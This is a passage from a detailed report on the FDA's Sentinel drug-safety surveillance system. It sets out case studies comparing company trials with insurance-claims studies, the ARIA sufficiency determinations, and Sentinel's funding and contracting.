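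An adjusted Mini-Sentinel study published by Alan Go and colleagues in 2017 found no significant overall difference between dabigatran and warfarin in bleeding outside the brain, but more gut bleeding on dabigatran among older patients and those with kidney disease. This partly supports the FDA's explanation. RE-LY's 2009 findings on how the two drugs compared for gut and brain bleeding were therefore correct.

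### What Boehringer knew about the dose

Neither the reports nor the insurance claims could show whether the same dose of dabigatran suited everyone. Boehringer had better information because investigators in its RE-LY trial had measured the drug in patients' blood. Cohen's (2014) *BMJ* investigation, *Dabigatran*, used company documents disclosed in American lawsuits, which Boehringer settled for $650 million.

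In an August 2011 draft paper, company scientists and outside researchers reported that blood levels varied about fivefold among patients on the same dose. Above a certain level, bleeding kept increasing while protection against stroke barely improved. By June 2012 the company had run a simulation suggesting that measuring each patient's level and adjusting the dose might reduce major bleeds by 30% to 40% compared with well-controlled warfarin. It did not give this simulation to the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). One employee had worried that testing could mean "a weaker value proposition."

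In March 2012 Boehringer briefed experts whom the EMA had convened to consider blood monitoring. The company's slides gave the variation in blood levels as about 2.3-fold. Most of the experts voted against routine monitoring, partly because nobody had told them the desirable range.

Boehringer said that the simulation did not reliably predict what would happen to patients and that regulators already had the trial data behind it. MDedge reports that the company called the *BMJ* article "biased" and "misleading." The first defense has some force, because a simulation is much weaker evidence than a trial in which doctors adjust the dose. The second puts some of the responsibility on the FDA, which could have analyzed the blood levels itself. One of its advisers remarked on the fivefold spread at a September 2010 meeting, but the agency did not pursue it. However, companies have no legal duty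 to hand over their internal analyses, and a regulator with limited staff may never run the most important ones itself.

A company spokesperson also told the *BMJ* that, by the FDA's analysis, bleeding rates did not appear to be higher on dabigatran than on warfarin. The spokesperson was referring to the unadjusted Mini-Sentinel result. Two months before that statement, the FDA had published the Medicare study, which found a higher rate of gut bleeding on dabigatran.

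### Rotavirus vaccine and blocked bowels

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in infants. The first American vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. The next year, reports to the government's vaccine database suggested that it caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The risk turned out to be about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

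Because of RotaShield, Merck tested its own vaccine, RotaTeq, on about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. Six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group had intussusception within six weeks of a dose. The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006. Merck's post-approval study covered about 85,000 vaccinated infants and also found no increase in intussusception.

Cases reported to the vaccine database still clustered in the first week after the first dose, which was slightly suspicious. But parents and doctors who remembered RotaShield might have been quicker to report a case that came soon after a vaccination. To settle the question, the FDA used the vaccine part of Mini-Sentinel. Katherine Yih and colleagues studied insurers' records of about 508,000 first doses of RotaTeq and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They confirmed the cases from medical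 charts, then compared the three weeks after each dose with the following three weeks in the same children. They estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses (95% confidence interval 0.2–3.2).

At that rate, Merck's trial, with 35,000 vaccinated infants, would have had about half an extra case, its follow-up study slightly more than one, and the insurers' records seven or eight. All three were therefore compatible with the same small risk, but only the insurers' records were large enough to detect it. The FDA had already added the finding to the vaccine's label in June 2013. The agency did not discourage vaccination, because rotavirus had been putting tens of thousands of American children in the hospital each year.

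The Mini-Sentinel data included too few doses of the rival vaccine, Rotarix, to measure its risk. A Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study in the same journal used a different network of health plans and estimated about five extra cases per 100,000 infants who received Rotarix.

### Saxagliptin and heart failure

After the dispute over Avandia, the FDA told companies in 2008 to show that new diabetes drugs did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart attacks and strokes, so AstraZeneca and Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold saxagliptin (Onglyza), paid for a trial called SAVOR. It randomly assigned 16,492 patients with diabetes who had heart disease or were at high risk of it to saxagliptin or a placebo, and followed them for about two years.

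The saxagliptin trial, reported in 2013, found that heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, its main outcome, were equally common in the drug and placebo groups. But 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.07–1.51).

Mini-Sentinel researchers had also been studying saxagliptin, and Darren Toh and colleagues published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2016. They compared 78,553 people starting saxagliptin with people starting one of several other diabetes drugs, and found no increase in heart failure with saxagliptin in any comparison. The hazard ratio against sitagliptin, which works the same way, was 0.83 (0.70–0.99), in saxagliptin's favor.

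Comparing two similar drugs can hide a harm they share, but a large randomized trial of sitagliptin found no increase in heart failure. If SAVOR was right, Sentinel's comparison of saxagliptin with sitagliptin should therefore have produced a hazard ratio of around 1.27, which its confidence interval excludes. Sentinel's shorter follow-up, averaging seven to nine months, doesn't explain the difference either, because the extra heart failure cases in SAVOR appeared mostly in the first year.

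Differences between the patients may explain part of the disagreement. Heart disease was more common in the trial than among typical users, although Toh's team also analyzed patients with a history of it separately. Doctors may also have avoided prescribing saxagliptin to patients with early signs of heart failure that the claims did not record. The trial result could also have been due to chance, since heart failure was one of several secondary outcomes. But a trial of alogliptin, another drug in the class, also found somewhat more heart failure, although that difference was not statistically significant.

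In April 2016 the FDA added a warning about heart failure to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin. The agency was right to trust the randomized evidence over its own study, at least until someone can explain why they differ. The FDA's independent study was more favorable to the manufacturer than the manufacturer's own trial, which had uncovered the problem.

### Montelukast and psychiatric effects

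Merck began selling montelukast (Singulair) for asthma in 1998, and later for hay fever. Parents and patients reported nightmares, agitation, depression and suicidal behavior, and the FDA added a warning about psychiatric effects to the label in 2009. By May 2019, the FDA's adverse event database contained 82 reports of suicide in people taking the drug.

The company's trials offered almost no support for a link between montelukast and suicidal thoughts. In placebo-controlled trials, one of about 9,900 patients who took the drug reported such thoughts, compared with none of about 7,800 on placebo. But investigators had not systematically asked patients about suicidal thoughts, so some cases may have gone unrecorded.

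Sentinel researchers then compared people with asthma who started montelukast with similar people who started inhaled steroids. The hazard ratio was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.90–1.24) for hospital admission with depression and 0.92 (0.69–1.21) for self-harm. Neither result suggests a large effect. Depression treated outside the hospital was less common on montelukast (hazard ratio 0.91, 0.89–0.93).

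That last figure is a reason to be careful with the others. An asthma drug is not thought to prevent depression, so the two groups probably differed in ways the adjustment missed. If those differences could produce a false benefit of 9%, they could also hide a small harm. Claims are also a poor record of the symptoms described in the reports. A child who has nightmares and becomes aggressive may never receive a psychiatric diagnosis, particularly if the parents stop the drug and the symptoms go away.

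In March 2020 the FDA gave montelukast a boxed warning, despite the findings of its own study. It also advised doctors not to prescribe the drug for mild hay fever, which patients can treat with other medicines. The FDA did not need proof that montelukast causes suicide to make this decision, because a small and uncertain risk can be too much for someone with mild hay fever but acceptable for someone with severe asthma.

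Whether montelukast has this effect is still unsettled. In a December 2023 paper, Sentinel researchers repeated the self-harm comparison with newer diagnosis codes and again found no association. In February 2026 they published *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*. Doctors' notes record many psychiatric events that insurance claims miss.

### Two alarms that faded

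In 2018 FDA staff noticed more reports of sudden death, relative to use, for paliperidone, an antipsychotic given as a long-acting injection, than for a similar injection of risperidone. This was unexpected because the body converts risperidone into paliperidone, so the two drugs should be about equally safe.

The Sentinel Initiative's *Drug Studies* describes how the FDA checked whether paliperidone increased deaths compared with risperidone. Researchers used Medicare records of more than 84,000 people starting paliperidone and more than 44,000 starting risperidone, and counted deaths from any cause in the first 14 and 28 days. Ninety percent of paliperidone users were under 65, compared with 66% of risperidone users, so the researchers weighted the data to balance the groups and also adjusted for age. They found no statistically significant increase in deaths with paliperidone, and the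 FDA took no action.

The other alarm came from published studies linking severe COVID-19 with proton pump inhibitors, a group of common heartburn drugs that includes omeprazole. Sentinel researchers compared users of these drugs with users of famotidine, another heartburn medicine, in data from April to December 2020. They got two statistically significant answers that contradicted each other:

| Patients | First analysis: hazard ratio for COVID-19 hospitalization | Follow-up analysis: range of hazard ratios |
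|---|---|---|
| Commercially insured | 1.55 (1.11–2.18) | 0.96–1.02 |
| Medicare | 0.83 (0.72–0.95) | 0.93–0.99 |

In the follow-up, the researchers adjusted for many more characteristics and found essentially no effect in either group. The FDA concluded that poor adjustment had caused the original conflict. That is probably right, but the follow-up also added at least two and a half years of data, which could also explain the change. If the researchers had looked only at commercially insured patients in 2020, the FDA's own system would have produced a plausible warning of a statistically significant 55% increase.

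### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, mimic a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior in people taking them. The versions sold for weight loss already carried a warning about this, based on experience with older weight-loss medicines, but the versions sold for diabetes did not. Semaglutide, for example, had the warning when sold as Wegovy but not as Ozempic.

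A preliminary review in January 2024 found no link, but the agency said the data were too limited to rule out a small risk (Deccan Herald, 2026). Individual trials had too few cases for a precise answer.

FDA staff responded by pooling 91 placebo-controlled trials from the companies' development programs, with 60,338 patients on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on a placebo. The FDA (2026) reported no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, or in depression, anxiety, irritability or psychosis. The companies had run the trials, but the agency chose the question and did the analysis. But trials of weight-loss drugs often exclude people with recent severe depression, so these results are weaker evidence about the patients most at risk.

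The Sentinel study included 2,243,138 ordinary patients with type 2 diabetes at ten data partners. They had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that acts on the kidneys, between October 2015 and September 2023. After adjustment, there were 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors, a hazard ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81–1.08), according to the Sentinel Initiative. The hazard ratio compared with another class of diabetes drugs was 0.94 (0.82–1.07).

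The upper limit of 1.08 corresponds to an 8% increase, or about one extra case of self-harm for every 10,000 people treated for a year. If the adjustment was adequate, a much larger increase is hard to reconcile with the data.

But many of the reports described suicidal thoughts, which the study did not measure. Insurance records include such thoughts only if a patient tells a doctor who then codes them. The study also compared drugs only in people with diabetes, while the warning was on drugs for weight loss. The FDA looked separately at patients with both diabetes and obesity and found no increase. For people with obesity and no diabetes, it only described how often self-harm occurred after they started the drugs. The pooled trials partly fill both gaps because they recorded thoughts as well as acts and compared the drugs with a placebo.

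On January 13, 2026, the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning from Wegovy, Saxenda (liraglutide) and Zepbound (tirzepatide). The agency then sent Novo Nordisk the warning letter about missing and late reports, two of which concerned suicidal thoughts and a suicide in patients taking semaglutide. The Sentinel paper on self-harm was published later, in March.

The missing reports do not undermine the decision very much, although the timing looks bad, because neither the insurance claims nor the trial results depended on how the company's call center handled complaints. This is the advantage of having more than one source. The failure would have been more serious for a harm that only the reports could reveal. The FDA is now using Sentinel to study another suspected harm of GLP-1 drugs, a form of sudden vision loss caused by reduced blood flow to the optic nerve.

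### Which harms each source can catch

How well a source worked depended mostly on how common the illness is without the drug, and on whether it leaves a record.

| Suspected harm | Without the drug | Recorded in claims? | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bleeding on dabigatran | Common at this age | Usually | Company trial, then adjusted Medicare study |
| Intussusception after RotaTeq | Rare | Yes, as a hospital emergency | Insurers' records, with charts |
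| Heart failure on saxagliptin | Common in these patients | Usually, if severe | Company trial |
| Psychiatric effects of montelukast | Common | Often not | Unsettled |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm on GLP-1 drugs | Thoughts fairly common, self-harm rare | Self-harm often, thoughts rarely | Pooled company trials and Sentinel |

Spontaneous reports revealed RotaShield's link to intussusception within about a year, because the condition is rare, sudden and easy to connect with a recent vaccination. Reports were a poor guide to the size of the risk for common events, as with dabigatran, but they still prompted most of the investigations described here. Montelukast is harder to judge, because reports may be the best available record of symptoms that don't appear in insurance claims.

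Insurance records did best with intussusception because the harm was severe, quick to appear and several times more frequent than usual in the week after a dose. Few hidden differences between patients could imitate an effect that large, and comparing each infant with itself removed many of those differences. Saxagliptin increased the rate of a common illness by only about a quarter. The false findings on montelukast and the heartburn drugs suggest that hidden differences can easily produce or conceal an effect of that size. Large randomized trials that record the outcome are much better at detecting these modest increases.

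Trials are also the usual source of measurements that ordinary care does not produce, such as blood levels of dabigatran. The sponsor tends to hold these data, so the FDA depends on the company to collect them and on its own staff to notice what they show.

Sentinel's findings in these cases were mostly reassuring. Only the rotavirus study led the FDA to warn of a harm that the company's trial had missed. The other studies eventually suggested little or no added risk or, in dabigatran's case, initially suggested less bleeding of every kind. Such results are valuable when a scare might lead patients to stop a useful drug. The evidence on GLP-1 drugs is fairly convincing because trials and insurance claims agree. But the saxagliptin study, with 78,553 users and careful adjustment, also looked reassuring, and the FDA still had to put a warning on the drug.

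## How often the FDA could do without a company study

The FDA used Sentinel or its pilot to look for an answer in every case above. But for most of the questions it has considered since 2016, the agency decided that Sentinel could not provide one. When that happens with a new drug, the FDA often orders the company to do the study, so these decisions show fairly directly how far Sentinel has replaced company studies.

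### How the FDA decides

Under the 2007 law, the FDA can order a study only if its own sources cannot answer the question. The agency calls its finding on whether ARIA, Sentinel's core system, can do so a sufficiency determination. Suppose it is about to approve an invented psoriasis drug that weakens the immune system, and its reviewers worry that the drug might cause lymphoma. They would go through these steps:

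1. The reviewers define the harm and the reason for studying it, which must be one of the three purposes in the law.
2. They ask whether adverse event reports could answer the question. In this case they could not, because people who take no drug also get lymphoma.
3. They ask whether ARIA could. Its data must identify the right patients, the drug and a comparison, the illness, and any differences between patients that could distort the result. Its standard programs must also be able to do the analysis. A failure on any of these points is enough to make ARIA insufficient.
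4. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA must do the study itself and cannot order the company to do it.
5. If ARIA is insufficient, FDA staff write a memo explaining why, and the agency publishes it with the approval documents. The FDA can then order the company to do an observational study, or a clinical trial if that would not be enough.

If the drug is already on sale, the FDA may look for other data instead of ordering a study. It also sometimes starts an ARIA study, then concludes from the early results that the system cannot answer the question after all.

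The FDA applies the test only to ARIA's own database and standard programs. It does not count supplementary health records or patient chart reviews, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). The FDA could therefore find ARIA insufficient for the pancreatitis question that researchers then studied with Sentinel's linked health records.

### One concern in eight

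From 2016 to 2024, the FDA considered 579 safety concerns for ARIA and found the system insufficient for 333 of them (57.5%). A safety concern is usually one drug paired with one possible harm. The 2023 assessment covers 330 of these concerns, from 2016 to 2021, and separates those for which the FDA was considering an order to the company. The middle row below is calculated from the other two.

| Concerns, 2016–2021 | ARIA sufficient | ARIA insufficient | Share sufficient |
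|---|---|---|---|
| FDA was considering an order to the company | 22 | 165 | 12% |
| All others | 111 | 32 | 78% |
| Total | 133 | 197 | 40% |

The top row is the relevant one for the FDA's independence from manufacturers. When the agency considered ordering a company study, usually while reviewing a new drug, it could do the work itself about one time in eight.

The 78% in the middle row makes ARIA look better than it is. FDA staff generally record that ARIA is insufficient only when they are about to order a study, so some questions that they plainly could not answer with ARIA are never counted. The concerns that the FDA did handle with ARIA also include 43 that were not about a particular illness. Many of these were about who takes a drug, which is much easier to determine than whether the drug causes harm.

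ARIA has replaced few additional company studies since 2021. By the end of that year, the FDA was using it in place of an ordered study for 22 risks of 11 drugs. Three years later, the total was 26 risks of the same 11 drugs, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's 2025 assessment. The four added risks involved two of those drugs. During those three years, the FDA found ARIA insufficient for 125 concerns that came up before approval. Drug companies told the agency in December 2025 that they had expected more findings of sufficiency as Sentinel matured.

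### Why ARIA falls short

The two assessments give the FDA's reasons. One concern can appear in several rows of the table because ARIA is often inadequate for more than one reason.

| What ARIA lacked | Concerns, 2016–2021 | Concerns, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, vital signs and similar clinical data | 89 | 60 |
| Standard programs able to do the analysis | 82 | 1 |
| Information found only in free text, such as doctors' notes | 73 | 25 |
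| A tested definition of the illness or other condition | 72 | 25 |
| Diagnosis codes that can identify the condition | 60 | 43 |
| Enough patients | 57 | 3 |
| A link to another source of data | 52 | 21 |
| Long enough records for each patient | 44 | 25 |
| Records of drugs bought without a prescription | 8 | 9 |

The second row falls from 82 to 1 mostly because the FDA left concerns about unspecified harms in pregnancy out of the later count. Those concerns had been a main reason for the 82. The FDA often wants to know about any harm to the baby from a new drug taken during pregnancy, but ARIA's standard comparisons work only when there is a particular harm to look for. Sentinel has had TreeScan for open-ended searches since 2019, but researchers are still testing it for pregnancy. The FDA has promised a standard process for deciding on pregnancy studies by September 30, 2027.

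The lack of detailed clinical data is the largest problem in both periods, and slides from the Sentinel System (2024) list it as a key reason for insufficiency. Matheny and colleagues, including Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA, write that data without this detail are "frequently deemed insufficient" for evaluating safety concerns. Linking more health records to claims would help only with harms common enough to show up in the smaller linked network.

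Some of the gaps are easier to fill. Sentinel researchers tested definitions of serious infection and lymphoma against patients' charts, which made it possible to use ARIA for six of the 22 risks it had taken over by 2021. In 2022 and 2023, the FDA found ARIA insufficient for four concerns, three of them about heart attacks, strokes and similar events, because it lacked data on causes of death. Sentinel added a link to national death records in 2024, which may allow studies of such concerns in future.

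Testing more definitions would not solve every problem. For about half of the concerns where the codes or the definition of the illness were a problem, ARIA also had some other problem identifying the illness. Cancers need years of follow-up even when the definition is good, and improving the database would not increase the number of people who take a rarely used drug.

### Ustekinumab and the other replacements

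In September 2016 the FDA approved ustekinumab (Stelara), already on sale for psoriasis, for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The drug suppresses part of the immune system, so serious infections were a concern. The FDA considered ordering the manufacturer to study them, but found ARIA sufficient and did the study itself.

Insurance records suited the question because many serious infections put people in the hospital and Sentinel had a tested definition for them. After reviewing the results, the FDA concluded that the label already described the risk adequately for patients with Crohn's disease and took no further action. The company had no role in choosing the comparison or the adjustments.

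The study was completed seven or eight years after the approval; the 2025 assessment gives the year as 2023 in one place and 2024 in another. The FDA approved the drug for ulcerative colitis, a related disease, in October 2019, and its ARIA study of infections in those patients was still in progress at the end of 2024.

Most of the delay in such studies probably comes from waiting for enough people to take the drug. At the end of 2024, the FDA listed 12 drugs with studies of this kind, apparently counting ustekinumab once for each disease. It had completed or closed the studies for four and was carrying out the final study for one. For the other seven, it was still monitoring how many people took the drug to see whether a study was feasible. All seven had been on the list for at least three years. Three of the unfinished studies are about lymphoma in patients taking newer immune drugs, so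 the FDA also has to wait for the cancer to develop.

ARIA has also replaced fewer company studies than the total of 26 risks suggests. The FDA has completed its work on 16 of the risks, and 13 of those belong to two specialized products. Eight are outcomes in patients treated with Ablysinol, an alcohol injection that doctors use to destroy part of a thickened heart muscle, and a company would probably have covered all eight in one study. Five are possible complications of Sinuva, a steroid implant for the sinuses. The remaining three are two kinds of blood clot with a contraceptive ring and infections in patients taking ustekinumab.

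The FDA has also planned ARIA studies of 22 other concerns that came up during drug reviews, for which it was not considering ordering a company study. None of the ARIA studies was complete by the end of 2024. Twenty of the 22 concerns cover the same four outcomes (heart attack, stroke and two kinds of blood clot) for four similar immune drugs, one of which is counted twice because the FDA is studying it in two diseases.

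Studies of drugs already on sale can also take years. In 2019 a registry of women who had taken the wakefulness drugs modafinil or armodafinil while pregnant suggested a higher rate of heart defects in their babies. The registry was small, and its comparison group came from birth records in metropolitan Atlanta, so the FDA used ARIA to investigate. Two analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no link with heart defects. Another in 2022 found no link with other birth defects, and the FDA was still reviewing those results as of Sentinel's 2025 assessment.

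By the end of 2021, the FDA had closed 54 of the 133 concerns it had taken to ARIA since 2016, each with a regulatory decision, according to Maro, Nguyen and colleagues in *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)*.

### How many decisions Sentinel affected

The FDA told drug companies at a December 2025 meeting that 784 Sentinel analyses had been completed since 2016, according to the minutes in its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). The analyses had contributed to 12 labeling changes, one product withdrawal, four public safety warnings, eight presentations to advisory committees and eight reviews of applications to sell a drug.

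These totals are hard to reconcile with the ones the FDA had published before:

| Period | Unit counted | Labeling changes | Advisory committees | Public safety warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 (Sentinel Operations Center) | Safety concerns | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2022–2024 (Sentinel Operations Center) | Mainly studies | 4 | 2 | No total given |
| 2016 to December 2025 (FDA) | Changes, presentations and warnings | 12 | 8 | 4 |

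The running totals fall from 11 to 8 and from 5 to 4, which is possible only if the unit changed. For example, the FDA studied whether the blood thinners apixaban, dabigatran and rivaroxaban caused severe uterine bleeding. It ran two descriptive analyses and one comparison, then changed the labels of the whole class of drugs. That work can be counted as three analyses, one study, three safety concerns or one labeling change. If the FDA's latest total counts labeling changes the way the 2025 assessment does, about eight were made before 2022, and they accounted for the 12 concerns in the top row.

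The Sentinel Initiative (2024) reported that ARIA evaluated 170 concerns from 2016 to 2023 and that 75 assessments contributed to regulatory outcomes. Those outcomes include decisions to take no action.

Sentinel appears much more useful when labeling changes are measured against closed concerns rather than analyses. Of the 54 concerns that the FDA had closed by the end of 2021, 12 (22%) contributed to a labeling change. Twelve changes from 784 analyses is only 1.5%, but most analyses were not going to change a label because they only counted patients or prepared for a later comparison.

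The size of Sentinel's contribution also varies widely. It was large for hydrochlorothiazide, a common drug for high blood pressure. The FDA compared people taking hydrochlorothiazide with people taking another type of blood pressure drug and found more non-melanoma skin cancer in the hydrochlorothiazide group, mostly squamous cell carcinoma in white patients who had taken large total doses. The agency added the finding to the label.

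Sentinel played a smaller part with beta-blockers, another group of heart and blood pressure drugs. The FDA noticed a published report of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant taking nadolol for a benign growth of blood vessels. It used Sentinel to find out how often children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The FDA also based its new warning on adverse event reports, published cases and poison center data. It counts Sentinel's study of montelukast among the evidence behind a stronger warning for that drug, though the study found no increase in psychiatric harm.

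### Reports still prompt most warnings

Adverse event reports have led to many more labeling changes than Sentinel has. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022) tracked the 603 potential signals that the FDA had posted from 2008 to 2019 based on these reports. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them and had taken action on 322 of those (78%), changing the label in 319 cases and issuing public warnings in 59.

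That is about 27 labeling changes for each year of signals, compared with a little over one a year for Sentinel. The two totals overlap, because the FDA may use Sentinel to follow up a signal from the reports. The 78% applies only to signals that FDA staff had already judged worth posting, so it is weak evidence of how reliable an ordinary report is. Even so, most of the FDA's warnings about drugs already on sale seem to begin with a report, and companies write most of the reports.

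Dhodapkar's team then looked for independent support for the FDA's decisions. They took the 82 signals that the agency had posted in 2014 and 2015 and found 1,712 relevant publications, 70% of which described single cases or small groups of patients. The FDA had resolved 76 of the signals:

| Evidence on the 76 resolved signals | Signals with relevant evidence | Signals where it supported the FDA's action |
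|---|---|---|
| Published research | 57 | 17 |
| Sentinel assessments | 4 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that the FDA either was relying on unpublished evidence or should have been evaluating signals more thoroughly. Another explanation fits some cases. If several patients have a rare allergic reaction within minutes of an injection, the FDA can reasonably add it to the label without waiting for a study, and perhaps nobody will ever do one.

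The zero for Sentinel is based on only four signals, so it is weak evidence that Sentinel tends to contradict the FDA. The small number of signals Sentinel had assessed is more informative. The signals date from the end of the pilot, before the FDA officially launched the full system, but the researchers searched for assessments up to December 2021, so Sentinel had had at least six years to study them.

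### When the company has to do the study

When the FDA finds ARIA insufficient, the company may not produce an answer either. For pregnancy studies, companies have traditionally set up registries, which enroll women who took a drug while pregnant and follow them until after the birth. Registries can record details that insurance claims lack, but they often fail to recruit enough women.

The FDA has responded by ordering more studies. After a public meeting in 2014, it began to require both a registry and a second study for the same drug, which usually uses existing databases. It set out this approach in draft guidance in 2019. The policy probably explains part of the rise in findings of insufficiency since 2016, because the FDA must make that finding before it orders either study.

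Sentinel already holds linked records of mothers and babies, but until recently its standard programs could not search them for harms that had not been specified in advance. Under these paired orders, the company therefore does its own database study, perhaps with similar insurance records, and chooses and pays the analysts. In these cases the FDA depends on the company mainly because Sentinel's software was not ready, which is easier to fix than missing data.

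The FDA can use the two sources together, as when it used ARIA to test a suspicion that arose from the modafinil registry. It also uses Sentinel to judge whether a study it has already ordered is feasible, for example by checking how many people take the drug.

Ordered studies may help the FDA act sooner. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) examined 260 drugs that the FDA approved since late 2013. For drugs with an ordered study at approval, the time to the first major safety action was about a third as long as for other drugs (time ratio 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.15–0.80). The actions were withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and public safety communications. But the FDA orders studies of drugs it is already worried about, so it might have acted sooner on these drugs anyway.

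### Is "no action" a result?

These figures could support the argument that Sentinel has changed little. The FDA used ARIA in place of an ordered study for only 11 drugs in nine years, and most of those studies were unfinished at the end of that period. Sentinel has records of more than 100 million people but has contributed to about a dozen labeling changes, and its saxagliptin study missed a harm that the company's trial found.

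Doernberg and colleagues found some evidence that the 2007 law as a whole made less difference than Congress had hoped. They compared 164 drugs that the FDA approved before the law took effect with 396 approved afterward, up to 2019. The agency took a major safety action within five years on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for the types of drug, they found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action.

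That study cannot establish whether Sentinel works. After adjustment, the first action came in an estimated 40% of the time it had taken before the law, but the confidence interval ran from 15% to 107%, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or with none. Among drugs that faced an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The later period also includes years when Sentinel was still a pilot. A lower share of drugs facing action could mean either that newer drugs are safer or that the FDA is less vigilant.

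In the Sentinel Operations Center's 2023 assessment, the FDA responds to critics that Sentinel studies most often led it to take no action, and that some of these studies gave it reassuring information. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA decided after 17 studies that no action was needed.

A finding that no action is needed is useful when the study could have detected the harm. The ustekinumab study looked for an illness that insurance claims capture fairly well, so its finding of no reason to change the label is informative for doctors and patients. A reassuring result on montelukast is much less informative because claims miss many of the symptoms, and counting both results as "no action needed" would hide that difference.

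Reassuring findings can also lead to a decision. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. From 2015, an FDA program required regular blood tests and documentation of the results. Sentinel analyses showed how patients used the drug, how well they kept to the testing schedule and how often their white cells fell, and researchers read some patients' charts with the help of language software. In November 2024, the agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was not necessary for safe use. The program ended in June 2025, which should make the drug easier to get.

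The FDA also ended special restrictions on alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome in women. The company withdrew it soon after its approval in 2000 because of reports of colon damage from poor blood flow. The drug returned in 2002 with safeguards, which the FDA relaxed in 2016. ARIA data from 2016 to 2020 showed that the colon damage was no more common than the label already stated.

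The FDA has also used Sentinel against a company's application. The maker of sotagliflozin applied to sell it to people with type 1 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Similar drugs can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Sentinel researchers studied people with type 1 diabetes whose doctors had prescribed such drugs without FDA approval for that use, and found that the rate of ketoacidosis had not declined between 2013 and 2024, despite years of experience with the drugs. In October 2024 the agency's advisers voted 11 to 3 that the company had not shown the benefits outweighed the risks, and the FDA had not approved the application by September 2025.

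## Who pays for Sentinel, runs it and supplies its data

When the FDA studies a drug through Sentinel, the drug's maker does not choose the question, do the analysis or pay for that study. But the agency depends on drug companies as a group for part of Sentinel's money, on an organization linked to an insurer to run the system, and on insurers for most of the records.

### User fees and appropriations

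Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992 under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), both when they apply to sell a new drug and every year after approval. Congress must renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials and industry representatives negotiate a commitment letter that sets out what the agency will do in return for the fees, such as how quickly it will review applications. The current version, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027.

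PDUFA VI and VII both provided money for Sentinel's annual running costs. According to the FDA, PDUFA VII also provided $14 million for pregnancy safety projects and $2.25 million for work on negative controls, which are tests for hidden differences between groups of patients. Congress pays for the rest through appropriations.

Outsiders, including the companies that help pay for Sentinel, cannot tell how much of its funding comes from fees and how much from appropriations. On December 10, 2025, industry negotiators asked for Sentinel's total spending in each fiscal year from 2018 to 2025, divided between the two. The FDA answered that these were historical costs and that its forthcoming contract documents would be a better guide to future costs. A week later, it gave them the spending ceiling on its Sentinel contract, which was already public and did not show the split.

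The clearest public figure for Sentinel's cost is the current contract, which the FDA awarded in March 2026. HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, lists it at up to $31.7 million over 18 months, or about $21 million a year. That is a little over half of what the FDA's old adverse event databases cost each year. The contract does not cover FDA staff salaries or the separate Sentinel network for vaccines and other biologic products. The ceiling can also change. The FDA raised the previous contract's ceiling during the COVID-19 pandemic and again when it extended that contract for a year.

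In the talks, industry held that fees should supplement appropriations, not replace them. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes a safeguard in the fee program with the same purpose. But the FDA declined to give the breakdown that people outside the agency would need to check whether fees have replaced public money for Sentinel.

### Harvard Pilgrim and the bridge contract

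Harvard Pilgrim has led Sentinel's main coordinating center since the pilot began in 2009. In 2019, to bring in more organizations, the FDA split the work among three centers and awarded a five-year contract to two consortiums, one led by Harvard Pilgrim and the other by the consulting firm Deloitte. The center that handled outreach to people outside the FDA has since completed its work and closed.

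The FDA extended that contract for a year, but it had not chosen anyone to run the next version of Sentinel when the extension was running out. In January 2026 the agency announced in *Intent to Award Sole Source Contract* (2026) that it would give Harvard Pilgrim a bridge contract without competition, to keep ARIA and the linked network of claims and health records running. According to HigherGov, the government said it did not invite other bids because only one organization could do the work. The FDA planned a similar arrangement that April for the biologics network, to avoid "costly delays and/or disruptions," as quoted in FedOps' *Intent to Award a Sole Source Contract* (2026).

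Harvard Pilgrim is a good choice for independence from drug companies because, as an insurer, it pays for its members' drugs and for their hospital stays when a drug harms them. But after 17 years, the FDA depends heavily on it. If Harvard Pilgrim stopped, the agency would lose most of the people who write the programs and know how to interpret the results, although the partners would still have their data. The FDA is also badly placed to bargain over the price, because it says only one supplier can do the job.

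### Insurers that also work for drug companies

The FDA cannot let anyone else use the records its data partners hold. In *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*, a report that PDUFA VII required, the FDA explains that each partner controls who may use its data.

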